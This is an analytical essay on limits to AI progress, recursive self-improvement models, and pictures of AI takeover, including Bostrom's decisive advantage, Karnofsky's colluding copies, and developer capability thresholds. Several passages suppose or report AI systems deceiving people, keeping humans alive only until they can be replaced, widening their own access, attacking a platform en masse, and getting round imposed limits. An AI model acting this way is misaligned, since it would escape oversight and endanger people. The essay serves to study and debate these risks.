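Neither limit rules out useful prediction. AlphaFold, the AI system behind a 2024 Nobel Prize, predicts the shapes of proteins without solving the equations for their electrons. It learned from shapes that laboratories had spent decades measuring, so in this case simulation replaced new experiments by drawing on old ones. A designer can also stick to molecules whose behaviour is easy to predict. A molecule that is hard to calculate exactly is a problem only for plans that depend on it, and a planner can often test that molecule or choose another.

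### Better experiments, and more at once

The tomato project had a maximum speed-up of five because growing took a fixed 20 weeks. Suppose those weeks were four five-week trials, and the grower planned each one after seeing the results of the last. If better planning made two of the trials unnecessary, growing would take ten weeks and the maximum would rise to ten. If the grower could run all four trials side by side, the maximum would rise to 20, but it could go no higher as long as one trial took five weeks.

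Protein design provides some evidence that better choices can reduce the number of experiments needed. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports on designs for proteins that attach to a chosen target. Against a target called RBX1, 40 per cent of the designs by Anthropic's Mythos Preview worked, compared with 3.7 per cent from human entrants in an earlier competition. At those rates, a 95 per cent chance of at least one success would take six designs from the model or 80 from the humans. The figures come from Anthropic, and TNW's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that the company still planned to publish more tests of the proteins. Because a laboratory can test many designs at once, needing fewer of them may save more money than time.

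Amodei expects much larger gains. He thinks a small number of discoveries, such as CRISPR and genome sequencing, drive most progress in biology, and that many more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as fast. He argues that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill, and that the discoveries could often have come sooner. Scientists had known of CRISPR since the 1980s but took about 25 years to see that it could edit genes. He also thinks most of these discoveries don't depend on each other, so researchers could pursue many in parallel.

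The argument is plausible, but it probably overstates the role of thought. Successful scientists have better ideas, but they also get better laboratories. Biologists spent some of those 25 years doing experiments to establish what CRISPR does in bacteria and how it cuts DNA, and a cleverer biologist in 1990 would still have had to do many of these experiments.

Automated laboratories could reduce the delays between experiments. Yoon and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents planned and carried out chemical syntheses. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that Anthropic is studying whether AI can run laboratory robots with very little human help, so the company does not yet treat this problem as solved. In another Anthropic test, Claude analysed two sets of raw data from chemical instruments in about 20 minutes each,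 but a contract laboratory had supplied the data.

A robot can work all night and start each experiment as soon as the last one ends, but it can't make bacteria divide much faster or learn within a week whether a drug is safe to take for ten years. Researchers may find quicker experiments that answer the same questions, and Amodei expects them to replace some work on live animals with work on cells. He therefore thinks inputs other than intelligence will limit AI heavily at first and less over time, though physical laws will not change.

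### Power, chips and repairs

An AI system also depends on physical work to keep running. Timothy B. Lee has pointed out that few robots, if any, are agile enough to mend overhead power lines or replace failed servers. If people stopped doing this work, the computers running the system would stop. Copying itself to computers in other buildings would protect the system against losing one building, but every copy would still need electricity and spare parts.

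If a data centre lost 5 per cent of its chips each year and nobody replaced them, about 60 per cent would still work after ten years. The power supply would probably fail long before that, because generators and cables need regular maintenance. A system that planned to outlast people would therefore probably have to find a way to maintain its power supply first, however many spare chips it had.

Robots may eventually take over the upkeep, but they would have to maintain each other as well as the power stations, and someone or something would have to make their motors, batteries and chips. Lee also doubts that a hostile system could build such an industry unnoticed, because a large factory needs permits and skilled workers, and the authorities would want to know what it was for. This is a good objection to a secret programme, but it is weaker if companies build the factories and robots openly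 for profit and a system gains control of them later.

Chip supply also affects how fast AI systems can improve. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more and faster chips, grows about tenfold a year. This is the product of three yearly factors: about 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for greater investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms. If hardware and investment stopped improving, effective computing power would grow only about threefold a year, and finding better algorithms also requires running experiments on chips.

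Genewein and colleagues name seven possible bottlenecks to superintelligence. Besides difficulties with research, new concepts and reliable tests, they list a shortage of good training data, the cost of energy and materials, the limits of present methods and a deliberate slowdown by society. They suggest a possible remedy for each, such as simulated data for the shortage of text, but leave open which would halt progress and which would only delay it.

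Dependence on people gives a hostile system a reason to keep them alive and working, at least until it can replace them, but no reason to be honest with them.

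## What the definition leads people to expect of advanced AI

People who define intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimisation tend to expect advanced AI to surpass human ability and keep improving, to speed up its own improvement, and to reach its goals by means that nobody foresaw. The definition alone supports none of these expectations, and each needs premises of its own. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) admits that he invented the definition for other purposes and that it may not suit questions about growth, since historical records seldom show how small a target somebody hit.

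### No ceiling at human level

The definition doesn't refer to humans, so it doesn't limit intelligence to the human level. The argument that machines will surpass humans starts with hardware. Yudkowsky points out that nerve cells fire at most about 200 times a second and send signals at less than a millionth of the speed of light. He estimates that computers could do the same thinking at least a million times as fast. At that speed, a year of thought would take 31 seconds.

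Genewein and colleagues add that digital systems can hold far more in working memory, move to better computers and share what one copy learns with all the others. They think machines are unlikely to stop improving near human level, at least if we count groups of machines as well as single ones.

But this shows only that more speed, memory and copies are possible. The expectation also depends on how much ability they would add. Yudkowsky himself doesn't think that sped-up humans would be superintelligent. In a ranking he calls informal, he puts better-designed minds first, faster or larger minds second, and a greater number of minds third.

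If effective computing power kept growing tenfold a year, it would be ten billion times greater after a decade. Genewein and colleagues describe two extremes for how ability might grow in response. If ability grows in proportion to computing power, it also becomes ten billion times greater. If each tenfold increase adds only one fixed step of ability, the decade brings ten steps, and the total gain depends on how big a step is.

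Chess offers evidence of both kinds. When a fixed program gets exponentially more computing power, its rating rises only roughly linearly. But Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, rated about 2,700, with the later program Deep Rybka 3, which reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power. Under the usual rating formula, Deep Rybka 3 should score about 95 per cent against Deep Blue. Diminishing returns on hardware therefore don't imply diminishing returns on ideas, although the ideas in this case came from human programmers.

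### What cognition yields when reinvested

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine far more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky questioned whether this was certain. He asked how large the returns on cognitive reinvestment are, meaning how much ability a system gains by using its existing ability to improve itself.

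The paper uses the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, to introduce the problem. Each neutron led on average to *k* new ones. The reaction grows when *k* is above 1 and dies away when it is below 1. Fermi's reactor ran at a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because a small share of the neutrons arrived late. If all of them had arrived promptly, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth depends on how long each round takes as well as on *k*.

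Yudkowsky describes three possibilities for AI:

- **A fizzle.** Each gain requires exponentially more work. Suppose 1,024 units of work produce 10 units of improvement, the logarithm of 1,024 to base 2. Adding those 10 units to the original work raises the result to only 10.014, and the next round adds almost nothing.
- **Steady combustion.** AI systems contribute to an economy that already reinvests its gains, and growth becomes faster but stays gradual.
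- **An explosion.** A system improves its own software, or gets hold of more computers, and can reinvest the gains quickly without waiting for new chip factories.

A simple growth model makes the dividing line exact. Suppose a system's ability, *A*, starts at 1 and improves by 0.1 × *A*^ε per year. When ability doubles, the yearly improvement is multiplied by about 1.4 if ε is 0.5, by 2 if ε is 1, and by about 2.8 if ε is 1.5.

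| Years | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | no finite value |

When ε is below 1, percentage growth slows over time, though ability still quadruples in 20 years. When ε is exactly 1, growth is exponential. Above 1, growth accelerates until ability becomes infinite in the model, though a real system would reach some limit first. The three cases are still hard to tell apart after five years, so someone who measured progress only over that period could not identify which case applied.

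Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion. His main evidence is that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so brains apparently did not become much harder to improve. He calls this summary "incredibly oversimplified". The evidence also comes from natural selection working on brains, and the difficulty of making further improvements may grow at a very different rate for a researcher working on software.

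### AI's share in AI research

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate whether AI progress can accelerate without more researchers or chips. In their model, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help people find better algorithms. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. For this loop to accelerate on its own, each extra point on the index must make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual increase per point since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent.

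The percentages compound, so the gap widens with each point. Over ten points, research productivity would have to quadruple, but at 9 per cent a point it would grow only by a factor of about 2.4. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not currently sustaining its own acceleration, but that the return has been rising and could soon cross the threshold.

The estimate relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. They also complain that people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Some use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, which has already begun. Others reserve it for growth faster than exponential or for research with no humans involved.

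Most of the striking figures come from the laboratories. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff who first copied short snippets from chatbots and later had agents write entire files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the company says Claude now writes 80 per cent of its code, up from less than 5 per cent before it previewed its programming tool, Claude Code. Code output per person has risen eightfold.

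Anthropic sells the tool whose effects it is measuring. The amount of code written also does not directly measure research progress. If coding takes up 40 per cent of research work and AI makes coding eight times as fast, research as a whole goes only about one and a half times as fast. Some of the extra code may also be code nobody would have bothered to write before.

Outside tests are rarer, and their results are less dramatic. METR based one on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times as fast, an average gain of about 4 per cent each. METR estimated that people needed roughly 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent, most of it spent on ideas that failed. It then had six AI models work on the March 2026 record, with a budget of up to $10,000. AI agents have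 made only small contributions so far. However, they started from a version that people had already improved a great deal, and a contest over a small model may not resemble research at a leading company.

Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They found no public data on how much computing goes into running AI researchers.

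Even accurate figures on the speed of progress would not settle the question. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number for AI research, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

reproduction number = gain in research productivity × share that survives ÷ increase in difficulty

Suppose an improvement could make researchers 20 per cent more productive, but only half of that gain survives testing and reaches the next system. If the improvement also makes further progress 12 per cent harder, the ratio of gain to added difficulty is 10 ÷ 12, or about 0.83, and the effect shrinks from one generation to the next. If 70 per cent of the gain survives, the ratio rises to about 1.17 and the effect grows. A company could therefore push the ratio above 1 by improving its testing and training process, without first building a cleverer model.

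In Burtsev's basic model, spending more on researchers and chips speeds up progress but doesn't change the reproduction number. Progress can be very fast while the number is below 1 and can look ordinary for some time after it passes 1. The number can also fall again as the remaining ideas get harder to find, so a period of self-amplification may end on its own.

An acceleration in AI research might also be confined to that field. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Computers can check many improvements to algorithms automatically, whereas good data on other practical work may be scarce. A system could therefore become superhuman at AI research while remaining mediocre at other work, such as running a shop.

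### Efficient relative to you

As the example of Deep Blue showed, people can expect a capable system to succeed without knowing how it will act. Yudkowsky explains that Deep Blue's programmers could not have predicted all its moves, because if they had been able to, they would have been at least as good at chess as the program.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* extends the idea from moves to forecasts. In its example, someone's uncle decides to buy Nintendo shares at $14.81 because he likes Super Mario. But the sellers know about the game too. If its popularity had been news to investors, the first to find out would have bought shares until the price rose too high for an easy profit. The price may still turn out to be wrong, but the uncle can't tell whether it is too high or too low.

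Yudkowsky and Soares call such a price epistemically efficient relative to the uncle, just as Carlsen's moves are instrumentally efficient relative to most chess players. Efficiency depends on who is being compared, and Carlsen's moves are not efficient relative to the chess program Stockfish.

If intelligence is cross-domain optimisation power, a superintelligence should not be expected to overlook an obvious flaw in its plan, as some critics think it would. It might still lack the means to carry out the plan, just as a flawless chess player can't win with only a king.

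Relative efficiency is much less certain to carry over to open-ended conflict. We trust Carlsen's moves because he has played many games under fixed rules, with all the pieces in view. Share prices are hard to beat because traders who spot an error can profit by correcting it, often within seconds. A struggle for control of a company or a country happens once, with hidden information and rules that either side may change. A system could be efficient in a simulation of such a struggle and still misjudge the real one.

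People can also use tools to find mistakes they would miss themselves. An amateur with Stockfish can find Carlsen's errors, and people might use other AI systems to find the errors in a hostile system's plan, provided those systems could find them and would report them. People who can't predict mistakes also don't necessarily lose. The uncle can't beat the market, but he can keep his money in the bank, and a government can suspend trading.

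In ordinary business, today's agents fall well short of this standard. For example, any customer with a phone could have spotted that Luna's book was overpriced. Before expecting a system to win in a given field, one would have to show that it was efficient there. Even then, we can't infer what the system will try to do, because its skill doesn't determine its goals.

### Four pictures of the future

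Writers who largely agree on what intelligence is expect very different things of advanced AI. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes six "cognitive superpowers": strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technological research, economic productivity and improving one's own intelligence. A system with the last of these could use it to gain the other five. If it gained them far enough ahead of its rivals, it would have a decisive strategic advantage, enough to take control of the world.

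Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI wouldn't need to be this brilliant to defeat humanity. He estimated that the computers needed to train the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. If those copies worked together against people, they might win because there were so many of them.

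Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through normal capitalist means, without any single AI system outthinking the world. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people will decide what AI is allowed to do.

| | Must self-improvement accelerate? | Must AI far exceed individual humans? | Can people limit what capable systems do? |
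|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Yes, enough to outrun rivals | Yes | Probably not for long |
| Karnofsky | No | No | Not if the copies act together |
| Patel | No | No | Left open |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | No | No, and they doubt that it will in many tasks that matter | Yes |

Hanson rejected the premise about outrunning rivals years before Bostrom's book. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects an argument the two began in 2008. Hanson imagines a company called UberTool that improves its tools, uses them to make better tools, and keeps the results secret until it can dominate most industries. He thinks the engineer Douglas Engelbart came closest to trying this. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, along with video conferencing and hypertext.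 But these tools didn't make the team radically more productive. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

Hanson concludes that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. He adds that leaders tend to have larger leads when success depends on a few crucial choices or when early wins make later ones easier, and smaller leads when information leaks and competitors share standards. Yudkowsky replies that the decisive condition is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. Engelbart's team, for example, could improve its software but not its own brains.

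The 82 small steps of the NanoGPT speedrun fit Hanson's account of how progress happens. They are weaker evidence about who will make that progress, because a company with a million artificial researchers could do the work of a whole research community itself. Burtsev's model shows another way sharing could matter. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Neither would amplify its progress alone, but together they would, because their joint reproduction number is 1.1. The whole industry would then accelerate, and no single system need gain a decisive lead.

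Karnofsky's picture doesn't depend on any of this. It requires that copies be cheap, that they share a goal people oppose, and that they have somewhere to run that people can't switch off. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years. The attack on Hugging Face by about 700 agents makes cooperation between copies more plausible, but those agents ran on computers that OpenAI could shut down.

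Patel thinks that training AI systems on valuable tasks such as coding, which is how companies now make them smarter, is not strongly related to power. He thinks the power would come from organisation. Genewein and colleagues suggest that automated firms might be good at organisation because an AI chief executive could talk to every employee, so the firm would need fewer layers of management. They leave open whether near-identical copies gain much from working together beyond doing more work at once. So far, the shop and café trials offer little support for Patel's picture of automated firms. His picture also assumes that the law will let such firms own property and sign contracts, or that human owners will do it for them.

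Narayanan and Kapoor reject the step from capability to power. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems beat champion debaters and professional fundraisers. These results come close to contradicting the prediction, but giving part of a £1 bonus to charity is hardly acting against one's interests in the sense Narayanan and Kapoor meant.

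Slow diffusion seems most likely where customers, regulators and cautious managers have to accept a system before it is used. It offers the least protection inside an AI company, which can use a new model for its own research on the day it finishes training. Given the distinction between narrow and broad capabilities, AI research could accelerate sharply while hospitals and building sites change slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor could then be right about the economy for years but wrong about AI companies.

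### Capability thresholds

Developers have to decide what to do before anyone knows which view is right. Several test their models for dangerous abilities and have committed to stronger protections if the results pass a set threshold. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model counts as High if it could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and as Critical if it could create unprecedented kinds of risk. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development because it can do damage inside the company.

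For self-improvement, High means that the model helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. Critical means either a superhuman AI research scientist or progress that stays five times as fast as in 2024. The fivefold test is easy to understand, but Burtsev's model shows that speed can mislead in both directions. A company might pass the test by buying more chips, or its research might start to amplify itself long before progress became five times as fast.

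The safeguards mostly limit access. A developer can restrict who uses a model's most dangerous abilities, refuse certain requests, keep the model off the internet, monitor its actions and protect its files from theft. The same model therefore poses different risks in different settings. A greenhouse program with the knowledge to pick every lock would not threaten the neighbours if it controlled only the vents.

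Capability alone is therefore an incomplete measure of risk. It indicates how strong the limits on a system have to be, but the danger also depends on what the system can reach, what it aims at and who is using it. A developer can't simply assess capability and access separately and combine the results, because a capable enough system may widen its own access, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) tries to account for this by setting levels for a model's ability to understand its situation and get round basic oversight.

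Fermi controlled his reactor with rods that absorbed neutrons, and he had calculated that the chain reaction would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers. Yudkowsky notes that uranium doesn't try to push the rods back out. An AI system might try to get around the limits placed on it, and nobody can yet calculate which model will be the first to succeed. Developers can set a level of ability at which they will tighten those limits, but this is useful only if that level is well below the one at which a model could defeat the tighter limits. They have to estimate that higher level from tests of weaker models.
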